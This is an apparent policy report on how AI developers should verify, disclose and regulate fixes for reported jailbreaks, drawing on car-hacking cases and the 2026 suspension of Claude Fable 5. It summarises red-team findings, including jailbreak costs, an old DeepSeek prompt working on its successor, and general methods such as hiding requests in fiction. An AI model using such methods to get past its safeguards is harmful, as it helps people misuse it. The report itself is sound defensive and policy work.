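If an attack's true success rate after the fix is *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one success. If 20 out of 20 attempts fail, testers can therefore rule out only success rates above roughly 15%. To support a claim that the fix blocks 99% of attempts, they need about 300 attempts with no successes. For 99.9%, they need about 3,000. If one attempt succeeds, the 99% claim requires about 475 attempts instead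 of 300.

The attempts also have to differ from one another. Suppose testers write 30 variants of a jailbreak and send each one ten times. If the classifier always treats a given variant the same way, the 300 attempts contain only 30 independent results, and the success rate on new variants could still be close to 10%. Even 300 distinct variants can't show how the classifier would perform against a determined outside attacker if they are all minor rewordings by the team that built it. A block rate is hard to interpret unless the developer also publishes how many distinct prompts were used and who wrote them.

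### What independent tests have found

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a leaderboard from the non-profit FAR.AI that measures the cost of an attack rather than the share of attacks blocked. In July 2026, FAR.AI used software to combine parts of known jailbreaks and send several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as cyberattacks. It then estimated how much an attacker using the same software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

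Finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain cost $58, and finding one for the cyber domain alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI warns that its result is "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Five days after publishing it, FAR.AI's chief executive co-wrote the article that mentions a universal cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two findings are compatible because a search with one set of techniques cannot rule out a jailbreak that uses others. The cost estimates also assume a low-effort attacker. For some of the models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

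Gray Swan's tracker measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and it covers newer models than FAR.AI's July test. It uses private test questions and both single messages and longer conversations. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, both less than half of Gemini 4 Neon's. At 2.9%, an attacker who made about 24 independent attempts would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

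Neither measure shows how many harmless requests the safeguards block. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. If it scored only refusals, a model that refused everything would get the top score. The index combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals withstand common adversarial techniques. Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models without separate safety classifiers, as an attacker would run them.

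A combined score is convenient for a buyer but less useful for checking a fix, because it could stay the same if a new classifier blocked more attacks and also more homework questions. Anyone checking a fix needs the two rates separately. The index also covers only harms with no legitimate use, so it probably provides little information about the security work near the edge of Fable 5's safety margin.

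The time that testers at Britain's AI Security Institute needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, according to *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a summary of a talk by one of the institute's researchers. The testers eventually jailbroke every system they tested. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, while those for other harmful content took ten minutes, which suggests that developers had put most of their effort into the worst dangers. The institute also found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks, so a developer should not expect a more capable successor to be safer without further work.

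### When an old jailbreak works on a new model

In May 2026, FAR.AI researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked without changes. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports a 100% success rate across requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Two other attacks each succeeded 99.6% of the time.

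The same model had refused every harmful request that the researchers stated plainly. It would have scored perfectly on a test made up of such requests, even though anyone could have found the prompt that got past its refusals.

Although DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an open-weight model, the researchers used DeepSeek's own hosted service, where the company could have blocked a publicly known prompt. They don't know whether DeepSeek tried and failed to fix the flaw or never tried. Either way, running the old prompt on the new model before release would have revealed the problem, and the researchers estimated that this attack takes about 15 minutes of effort.

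An old jailbreak can also do more harm in a newer model, because the newer model may be more capable. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models progressed from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to some expert-level ones in 2025. If a jailbreak reappears, staff should therefore grade its severity again instead of reusing the old grade.

### A closure test for a reported jailbreak

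No common standard defines when an AI developer may call a reported jailbreak fixed. The following test is a proposal based on the car case and the statistics above.

1. Repeat the original report. Testers first run the prompt on the version the finder used, to confirm that it works in their setup. They then run it on the repaired version. If it never worked in their setup, its failure after the fix proves nothing.
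2. Try close variants. People who did not build the fix write new versions of the technique and apply it to other harmful subjects. The developer must not have used these prompts to train the classifier.
3. Cover other versions, now and later. Testers repeat the attempts on older models still in service and on copies run by cloud companies. The developer then keeps the prompts, under tight security, and runs them on every new model and every new classifier before release.
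4. Measure over-blocking. Testers compare the old and new safeguards on harmless requests, as in the impact assessment, and report the change next to the block rate.

The pass mark should depend on the jailbreak's severity. For a minor one, 300 distinct attempts without a success might be enough. A universal jailbreak that gives serious help with weapons should require at least 3,000, which is still far fewer than the several hundred thousand prompts in FAR.AI's test. The limit on over-blocking should also vary, since a developer might accept blocking more harmless biology questions to stop a weapons jailbreak than harmless coding questions to stop a trivial one.

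This need not delay urgent fixes, because the developer can deploy a new classifier first and keep the report open until the classifier has passed. Writing 3,000 substantially different variants is a more serious difficulty. Software can generate many variants, but they may all resemble one another, so human testers should write some, and the published result should include how many they wrote.

UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to confirm every year that their protections still work. AI developers replace models and classifiers so often that a yearly check would miss many changes, so they should retest each fix at every release, and also when somebody publishes a new technique related to the one the fix addresses.

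For most reports, a team inside the company other than the one that built the fix can run the test. Insiders still have the old version, which outsiders can't reach after the update. The finder should also get a chance to try again. Finders may want the fix to fail, especially if another success earns another reward, but this bias does little harm because staff can check whether a new prompt works.

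For the most severe jailbreaks, someone outside the company should repeat the second and fourth steps with prompts the developer has not seen. The developer gains from declaring a dangerous flaw fixed, and it could easily choose variants that its classifier handles well. In the car case, Hyundai and Kia supplied the lists of patched cars, but the Highway Loss Data Institute had the insurance claims and did the analysis. Similarly, an AI developer could provide access to the old and new versions, and a government institute or an organisation such as FAR.AI could bring its own prompts.

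Outside testers are in short supply. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers said they were getting days instead of weeks to study models before release, and that large tests were becoming too expensive. A closure test is smaller than a full evaluation because it starts from a known technique, but outsiders still could not repeat it for every report. They could repeat it for all the universal jailbreaks and for a random sample of the other reports, chosen by someone other than the developer.

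If an outside tester finds a variant that works, the developer should reopen the report under its original date. Otherwise the developer could restart its repair deadline each time it released a weak fix.

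## Deciding when to publish and how much

Once a fix has passed its tests, the company and the finder have to agree on what to tell the public. If the fix is slow, they may have to decide before it exists. In the car industry, the right decision has depended mostly on where the flaw was, since a company can repair its website in a day but can't replace the chips in millions of car keys.

### What an embargo is for

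An embargo gives a company time to fix a flaw before attackers learn about it. But a known publication date pressures the company to fix a flaw it might otherwise leave open. Once the flaw is published, users can sometimes protect themselves, and other companies can check their products for the same mistake.

Secrecy also protects people less as time passes, because somebody else may find the flaw. If, for illustration, attackers had a 5% chance of finding it each month, the chance that they had found it would be about 14% after three months and 71% after two years. The monthly chance may be higher for jailbreaks, since researchers have found large numbers of universal jailbreaks just by combining public techniques.

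The most common deadline is 90 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made it the norm after starting work in 2014. If the vendor fixes the flaw in time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so users can install the patch. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor gets only seven days to fix it.

Ninety days is a convention, and other groups have chosen different periods. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days. Academic cryptographers have typically allowed six weeks for software and six months for hardware, which takes longer to replace. Anthropic has used 90 days for flaws it finds in other companies' software, so AI developers are at least familiar with that period.

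### Two years of silence about a car key

The Megamos Crypto chip sits inside a car key and proves to the immobiliser that the key is genuine. Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo used it. *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2015) described three ways to recover the chip's secret code. A thief could then start the car with an electronic copy of the key.

The first attack exploited the cipher's design, so it worked on every car that used the chip. The attacker had to eavesdrop on two exchanges between the car and its key, then run a computation that would take about two days on a specialised machine. The second took 30 minutes and worked on chips whose memory was unlocked or had a publicly known PIN. The third took a few minutes on a laptop because some carmakers had set the first 32 of the code's 96 bits to zero.

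The dispute over publication lasted much longer than any of the attacks:

- **November 2012:** The researchers tell the chip's manufacturer, EM Microelectronic, what they have found.
- **May 2013:** Volkswagen learns about the paper, which the researchers plan to present in August.
- **25 June 2013:** The High Court in London grants an interim injunction against publishing the technical contents.
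- **August 2013:** The conference programme offers a talk on the background to the research, without its technical core.
- **12 August 2015:** The researchers present the paper, with one sentence removed.

The manufacturer knew six months before Volkswagen did, apparently because nobody had passed the warning along the supply chain. In the PerfektBlue case, a carmaker missed the Bluetooth patch in a similar way.

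Volkswagen asked the researchers to cut the sensitive material, but they refused because they thought the public had a right to know about the weaknesses, according to York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*. The judge accepted that academic free speech was valuable but gave more weight to "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". In 2008, a Dutch judge had reached the opposite decision in a case about the Mifare Classic smart card chip, according to Communications of the ACM.

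During the ban, Verdult and colleagues published a cryptographic hash of the paper, a string of characters computed from its text. Anyone who later obtained the paper could compute the hash again and confirm that the text had existed in 2013. A jailbreak finder could likewise publish a hash during an embargo to prove who found a method first without revealing it.

The sentence the researchers eventually removed described one component of the chip's calculations. Verdult said that removing it made the attack much harder to recreate (Cluley, 2015, *Silenced for two years by Volkswagen, car hackers reveal their paper*). The researchers also withheld the software that carried out the attack. A later article, *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer* (Verdult and Garcia, 2015), used letters in place of the names of cars that had weak codes. If the two sides had agreed on these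 limits in 2013, they might have avoided a two-year ban, though it is unclear whether Volkswagen would have accepted such a small cut.

It's hard to say what the ban achieved. The researchers understood that somebody had taken measures against the second and third attacks, but stopping the first required completely redesigning the cipher, which could not help cars already on the road. Owners with the right equipment could have blocked the second attack themselves by locking the chip's memory, but the ban delayed the paper that explained how. Locksmith software containing the secret algorithm had been online since 2009, so a capable criminal could have done the same research.

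There is also no good evidence on whether publication led to thefts. Before the research began, police had told the researchers about unexplained car thefts and suspected that thieves were using electronic diagnostic devices. Matthews (2015), in *Volkswagen spent years hiding this huge security flaw*, quoted a report that keyless theft accounted for 42% of vehicles stolen in London, but that figure includes other techniques and predates the paper's release. Verdult and Garcia's article mentions no thefts resulting from publication, but it came out only four months afterwards.

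### Two website flaws and their full publication

The Kia and Subaru cases were much simpler because both flaws were on the companies' own websites.

| | Kia | Subaru |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 11 June 2024 | 20 November 2024 |
| Fixed | By 14 August, 64 days later | 21 November, about 16 hours later |
| Published | 26 September 2024, 107 days after the report | 23 January 2025, 64 days after the report |
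| Withheld | The finished attack tool | An employee's email address and some location data |
| Known misuse | None, according to Kia | None, according to the finder |

*Hacking Kia* describes how the security researcher Curry and four others falsely registered as a dealer on a Kia website. Using a car's number plate, they could take over its online account in about 30 seconds, then locate, unlock and start the car. The attack worked on most recent Kias, even those without an active subscription to the online service.

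Curry had to ask Kia where to send the report and sent four reminders. On 14 June, Kia said it was investigating. Curry's timeline shows no further reply until 14 August, when Kia said it had fixed the flaw and was testing the repair. He published only after checking the fix himself.

Curry and Shubham Shah found that they could reset a Subaru employee's password without any confirmation. The site's second login check ran only in the browser, so they removed it. Curry writes in *Hacking Subaru* that an attacker could then unlock almost any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada or Japan, and see where it had been over the past year.

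Both posts contain the exact web requests the researchers used. Publishing them was reasonable because the repaired servers reject those requests for everyone, so an attacker gains little from reading them. Waiting for the fix was also reasonable, because an early warning would have been much more useful to a thief than to Kia owners, who could have done very little with it.

The assurances about misuse are weaker than they look. Curry pointed out that a Subaru employee could look up a stranger's details without raising an alarm, since such lookups are part of the job. An attacker using a stolen employee account might have looked the same in the logs.

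Other companies also learned less from publication than they might have. The Kia post, which described a flaw in a website meant for dealers, appeared eight weeks before Curry and Shah broke into Subaru's employee site. Subaru's staff could have read it and checked their own internal sites, but either they didn't or they missed the flaw.

### Five layers of information about a jailbreak

A repaired jailbreak is usually more like the Megamos cipher flaw than the Kia website flaw, because a variant may still work, or the original prompt may work on another company's model or, as happened with DeepSeek, on the same company's next model. Publishing every step, as Curry did with the Kia flaw, would therefore often be dangerous even after a fix.

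Barton-Cooper and Gleave would treat full prompts and outputs differently from general descriptions. Dividing the information further would let some of it come out sooner. The default times below are proposed for serious jailbreaks of hosted models, and "fixed" means the repair has passed the closure test described earlier.

| Layer | Default time for publication |
|---|---|
| That the jailbreak exists | When a first protective measure is working, or 30 days after the report, whichever is sooner |
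| Which models it affects | When each model is fixed, or 90 days after the report, whichever is sooner |
| Severity and area of harm | For cyberattacks, with the first notice; for weapons, with the names of the models |
| General class of method | 30 days after the last known affected model is fixed, or 180 days after the report, whichever is sooner |
| Working prompts and harmful outputs | Prompts only if tests show they no longer work on current hosted models; dangerous outputs never |

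News that a jailbreak exists gives attackers some encouragement but little practical help. They already have good reason to assume one exists, since testers at Britain's AI Security Institute broke every system they tried. Some attackers are already looking for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. A company that has advertised its model as unbroken should also correct that claim quickly. Project Zero offers a precedent for early announcements with few details. In 2025 it began a trial of announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which vendor and product were affected, but no technical details.

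Publishing the names of affected models helps attackers choose targets, so each name should normally be withheld until that model is fixed. Naming each model separately prevents a company that is slow to fix its model from delaying news about a faster company's model.

How much to publish should depend on the area of harm as well as its severity, because the public can act on some warnings but not others. Security teams that learn a model has been helping people break into computer systems can install patches sooner and watch for more attacks. News that a model gives good advice on nerve agents can help a would-be poisoner, but households can do nothing useful with it. Governments should still hear about it at once, in confidence.

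The class of method is the hardest layer to judge. A description such as "The finder hid the request inside a fictional story" helps other developers test their models, but it may also let a skilled attacker rebuild the prompt. The extra 30 days give developers time to find variants they missed. The description should name the weakness without giving the order of steps, the wording or the settings that made the attack reliable. The Megamos researchers cut one sentence from their paper, which suggests that leaving out a small, well-chosen detail can make an attack much harder to copy.

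Working prompts have the least public value because most readers of a public report can understand the flaw without being able to reproduce it. Developers and vetted researchers need the prompts to test safeguards, but can get them through a secure archive. Harmful outputs stay dangerous even after the flaw is fixed.

Suppose a finder reports a universal cyber jailbreak on 1 March. The developer blocks the known prompts on 3 March and announces the same day that it has received a report of a severe cyber jailbreak. Its new classifier passes the closure test on 25 March, so it names the affected model. A rival finishes its own fix on 20 April and names its affected model too. The finder publicly describes the general method on 20 May, but the prompts stay in the archive.

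Evidence of misuse should bring the first three layers forward. If criminals already have the method, silence mainly keeps the information from their targets.

### Jailbreaks that nobody can fully fix

A fixed deadline is based on the assumption that the company can finish the repair. If a jailbreak transfers to models nobody has tested, or keeps working in new variants, publication could help attackers for years. Longer embargoes don't solve this, because a rule that researchers must wait for a fix would stop them from ever publishing flaws that can't be fixed. Under that rule, the Megamos cipher would have remained secret for as long as any affected car was on the road.

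Staged release addresses much of the objection. The 90-day deadline requires publishing the names of the models and the severity of the jailbreak, but the prompts stay private for as long as they work. The general description could still help someone attack a model whose developer never heard about the jailbreak, which is a good reason to extend the 180-day limit in some cases.

Old copies of an open-weight model will always be vulnerable to an old jailbreak, but anyone who has the weights can also train the model to stop refusing. Publishing a jailbreak prompt does little more than save that person time. Requiring a prompt to fail on every downloaded copy before it can be published would keep almost all prompts secret forever, for little benefit.

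The developer shouldn't decide on extensions alone, since a delay also spares it embarrassment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. The clearinghouse could also decide on extensions. The developer would have to show what it had tried, which attacks still worked and how more time would help. The finder could respond, and the clearinghouse would publicly announce any extension it granted.

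Each extension should last perhaps 30 days and then expire unless the clearinghouse renews it. In the Megamos case a court acted as the independent third party, but its interim order applied "until further notice" and the ban lasted two years. Judges also have to learn the technical issues quickly from the two sides, whereas a clearinghouse with its own testers could check whether a prompt still worked.

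Such a body would have weaknesses. If the developers paid for it, it might grant extensions too easily, and its archive would be a valuable target for thieves. But secrecy with no end date also has risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to a researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities. They blame the publication on companies that make legal threats or break their promises. Someone angry enough to publish everything at once will not separate it into layers. A finder should therefore be free to publish the first three layers at 90 days if the company has stopped replying, and any non-disclosure agreement should allow this.

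### Statistics that reveal slow fixes without revealing methods

Some jailbreaks will be too dangerous to describe individually for a long time, but developers can still publish totals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to report how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long each model's developer takes to fix them. They also want a count of cases in which a company's leaders overrule an independent expert's grade, so that a company that did this often would hurt its reputation. They want the Frontier Model Forum's members to disclose how much they use their private sharing agreement.

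AI developers have published some of this information. Anthropic's account of the Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5 is the closest thing to a public report on a resolved case, and it covered most of the five layers. But Anthropic published it after the government had forced the model offline, so it is weak evidence of what a company would disclose about a jailbreak that nobody else had noticed.

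OpenAI's six reports on misaligned models and the figures from Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge do not show how many jailbreaks outsiders report in a normal month or how long each company takes to fix them. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that the public and policymakers still could not see how quickly developers were responding.

A useful quarterly table would give the number of reports received, confirmed, fixed and reopened for each model and severity level. It would also count missed deadlines and extensions. If there were only one or two severe cases, the developer could combine several models or quarters so that readers could not use the numbers to identify a jailbreak still under embargo.

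Readers would have to interpret the totals carefully. A company with an open reporting channel will receive more reports than one with only a feedback button, and may look less safe as a result. A company can also improve its figures by grading jailbreaks as less severe, so an outsider should check a sample of the grades.

Averages can hide the worst cases. If a developer fixes nine jailbreaks in two days each and takes 200 days to fix the tenth, its median time to fix is still two days. That median excludes reports that are still open, so the developer should also publish the age of its oldest unfixed report at each severity level.

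## When a regulator stops sales or withdraws access

If a company won't fix a serious flaw, or takes too long to fix it, an authority may have to step in. Car regulators have a range of powers to do this, most of which let owners keep driving their cars. In June 2026, the US government had no similar range of powers for AI models. When it learned of a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, it used export law, and within hours nobody in the world could use the model.

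### What regulators can do about an unsafe car

NHTSA's mildest power is to open an inquiry and demand a maker's records. A few complaints or a published hack can be enough to prompt one. The maker can ask NHTSA to keep trade secrets confidential and can keep selling the cars during the inquiry. The inquiry into Harman's radios after the Jeep recall ended at this stage because NHTSA found no reason to suspect the same flaw elsewhere.

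A recall is more forceful. Makers start most recalls themselves. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, the duty begins once the maker decides in good faith that a defect affects safety, even though people call these recalls voluntary. An "influenced" recall is one the maker starts after NHTSA begins investigating, often to avoid a formal finding against it.

If the maker still refuses, NHTSA can order a recall. It must first make an initial decision, based on tests, inspections or other research, that a safety defect exists. It must immediately send the maker this decision and the information behind it, and publish a notice. The maker and anyone else with an interest can argue that there is no defect, or that the defect doesn't affect safety. NHTSA can make a final decision and order the maker to notify owners and remedy the defect only after they have had this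 chance to respond.

The maker can then go to court. If a judge suspends the order, the maker isn't liable for failing to carry it out while it is suspended, according to *49 USC 30121*. But NHTSA can require the maker to send owners a provisional notice explaining that the regulator has found a defect and that the maker is contesting the decision. Owners can then decide how much to drive while the case continues.

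Recalled cars stay with their owners. Under the U.S. Code, the maker chooses whether to repair the car, replace it or refund its price less depreciation. The remedy need not be free if the first buyer bought the car more than 15 years before the recall notice. If the maker chooses repair but hasn't fixed the car adequately within 60 days of the owner bringing it in, it has probably taken too long and must then replace the car or refund the owner. NHTSA can make a maker speed up a slow recall if delay risks serious injury or death and more parts or workshops would help.

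NHTSA can seek civil penalties from makers that break these rules, for instance by reporting a defect late. It needs evidence of the violation but doesn't have to show that anyone was injured, and the maker can settle or defend itself in court. A fine can't replace a recall because it doesn't repair any cars.

Once a dealer has received a recall notice, it can't deliver an affected new car until the car is repaired, and no further evidence is needed for this ban to apply. If the recall was ordered, the ban doesn't apply while a court has blocked the order. Rental companies must stop renting affected cars within 24 hours, or within 48 hours if the notice covers more than 5,000 of their vehicles. If the repair isn't ready, they may rent a car after making a temporary change that removes the danger. Private owners can keep driving unrepaired cars.

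Countries with type approval can go further and withdraw a maker's cybersecurity certificate or the approval of a vehicle type. UN Regulation No. 155, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, allows an authority to withdraw an approval if the maker breaks the Regulation's requirements or if sample vehicles fail to meet them. The authority doesn't have to show that anyone is in danger. It must immediately inform the other countries that apply the Regulation. The Regulation has no appeal procedure, so a maker would have to appeal under national law. Withdrawal stops new cars from reaching buyers but doesn't repair those already sold, so a country with type approval needs recall powers too.

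### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. A source close to the company, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and officials had not objected. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had got the model to provide restricted information about cyberattacks. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

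Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so its motives puzzled observers. One unnamed source in Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, says the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon would not discuss the details.

Anthropic and the Trump administration describe 12 June differently. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. The officials cited a national security threat but gave no details. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. The administration imposed the controls "reluctantly" after Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks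 says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

Both accounts could be true. Nobody can retrain and test a classifier in 90 minutes, so a demand to fix or withdraw the model that day was in practice a demand to withdraw it. Anthropic could perhaps have sent all requests about computer security to a weaker model for a few days, but neither account mentions such an offer.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before it could give any "foreign person", anywhere, access to either model, and it faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by News Times. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic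 employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

The models returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

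Lutnick explained publicly that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks" the models now presented, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means that a product reaches people who should not have it. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke these promises, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

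### The dispute over how serious the jailbreak was

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's later tests, in which weaker models matched Fable 5's results, supported this account.

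Most of the detail supporting Anthropic's position comes from Anthropic itself. Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents, but Anthropic had given her the report. Anthropic also wrote that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This would be a notable concession if CAISI had published it itself, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls.

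The government has published even less. Officials reportedly suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Nolan notes that the evidence was unclear and that Anthropic said the White House had never raised the suspicion with the company. Confirmed use by a hostile group would be a much better reason for haste than anything known to be in Amazon's report.

On the available evidence, Anthropic's low grade is more convincing than Sacks's description, because it rests on a comparison that anyone with Amazon's report and access to the other models could repeat. But the comparison covered only the tasks in the report. The same technique might have worked on harder tasks, where Fable 5 is far ahead of other models, so officials had reason to want that tested before they relaxed.

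The fix went further than Anthropic's own grade required. The new classifier blocked, in over 99% of cases, something Anthropic regarded as routine defensive work, and it interrupted users' ordinary coding more often. A company that wants access to its product restored has good reason to accept these interruptions, whatever it thinks of the risk.

### The Fable 5 order compared with a car recall

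| | Ordered recall of a car in the US | Order on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute written for safety defects | Export rules written mainly for goods and technology that go abroad |
| Severity standard | Unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in one | None stated in the letter |
| Proportionality | The maker remedies the defect and owners keep their cars | The order barred all foreign users, and in practice everyone lost access |
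| Right to contest | Before the final decision, and in court afterwards | Only after the order took effect, through a licence application or a lawsuit |
| Effect on users | Usually a free repair | No access to the model for more than 18 days |
| Public record | Notice of the initial decision, with the evidence available on request | A letter that reached the public through the press, without the evidence |

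The legal basis was the weakest part of the order. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, without public notice, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence uses in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from every country.

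It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. The rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Someone who uses Fable 5 receives answers but never sees the model's weights or source code. The government could reply that people can use a model's answers to train a copy of it, a practice called distillation. The essay argues against this because the rules don't treat releasing compiled software as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the compiled version.

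Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the authority more plausible. The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, which could cover a model's instructions for a cyberattack. That theory supports an order against dangerous answers better than it supports a ban on all foreign use. He wrote that the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. The one early court challenge did not settle the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer that had lost access, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after the models became available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

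Four members of Congress sent Lutnick a dozen questions on 18 June, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They asked what tests the department had relied on, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the order. In an ordered car recall, the regulator must send the maker the information behind its initial decision, so the maker would already know what tests the regulator had relied on.

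### Fast action, and the tool the government chose

A recall order would have been too slow if the jailbreak had been as bad as Sacks described. A prompt can spread around the world in hours, and nobody should have to wait for a notice and a hearing while criminals use it against hospitals. A developer also has a financial interest in rating jailbreaks of its own models as minor, and officials may have intelligence that they can't publish.

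Suspending a hosted model is also easier to undo than most measures regulators take on cars. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the day after the controls ended, while the damage from a successful attack on a power grid could last for months. If officials can't yet tell whether a jailbreak is trivial or catastrophic, a short suspension that proves unnecessary may do less harm than leaving a dangerous model available.

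That reasoning supports a suspension of a few days. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had reported that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, and government testers could have checked this claim over a weekend. If they confirmed it, keeping Fable 5 offline would have done very little to hinder attackers, who could have used one of those other models.

An export rule was a poor tool even for a short suspension because it restricts access by nationality rather than by what users do. If Anthropic had been able to follow the order exactly, an American criminal would have kept access to Fable 5 while a British hospital lost it. The order also shut out foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped repair the safeguards. It covered Mythos 5 as well, even though the reported jailbreak bypassed safeguards on Fable 5 and only a small number of trusted partners could use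 Mythos 5.

Those partners were using the model for defence. CEPA, a think tank, argued that an order meant to stop attackers had hurt defenders. Anthropic's comparison weakens this argument a little, because defenders could also use other models for the simple tasks in Amazon's report, but only Mythos 5 could do the harder work.

The episode may also make companies less willing to report problems. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, quoted by Nolan, warned that it could discourage AI developers from being open with the government about their models. A carmaker that reports a defect knows roughly what will follow, but after June, a developer that reports a jailbreak has to consider that it might lose its main product the same day. An article in Lawfare also described a loss of trust among foreign customers that would be hard to repair.

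Days before the June order, Amodei argued that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. Anthropic complained that the order was not based on such an assessment and followed no clear process.

### Anthropic's own pause in November

In November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the pause would last until the company's misuse filters improved. This resembles a carmaker stopping deliveries before a regulator asks. The pause doesn't affect models people already use, and it gives staff time to fix weaknesses in new ones before outsiders can exploit them.

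The pause is also limited because it is voluntary. Anthropic decides when the filters are good enough, whereas a dealer can't decide alone to sell an unrepaired new car. Rivals can also release their models during the pause.

Amodei also proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training, alongside mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. He opposed a general pause. The power to block training would apply much earlier than anything in his June proposal, but it would do little about a jailbreak of a model already on the market. To respond to a jailbreak, a government needs the power over deployment that he described in June, with rules about when to use it and for how long.

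### A ladder of responses for jailbreaks

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposed a new agency with graduated powers. For a credible and acute threat, the agency would carry out an emergency review within 72 hours and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to issue a written decision within 30 days, and orders would lapse if it missed its deadlines. Courts could review the result. A narrow jailbreak might lead only to a patch and closer monitoring.

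The ladder below combines some of Rasser's time limits with regulators' powers over cars. The triggers and the other limits are proposals, and in the United States the compulsory measures would need a new law.

| Response | Trigger | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | A credible report of a jailbreak that could cause serious harm | The developer gives the authority the method, its severity grade and the results of its search for misuse | Reply within 72 hours, or 24 for a universal jailbreak |
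| Developer's own fix | Staff reproduce the jailbreak and find that it adds to what existing tools can do | The developer adds temporary protection, sets a deadline and reports its progress | 30 days |
| Ordered fix | The developer disputes the finding or misses its deadline, and the authority's testers reproduce the jailbreak | The authority sends its evidence, hears the developer and sets a deadline | 7 days to respond, then up to 30 to fix |
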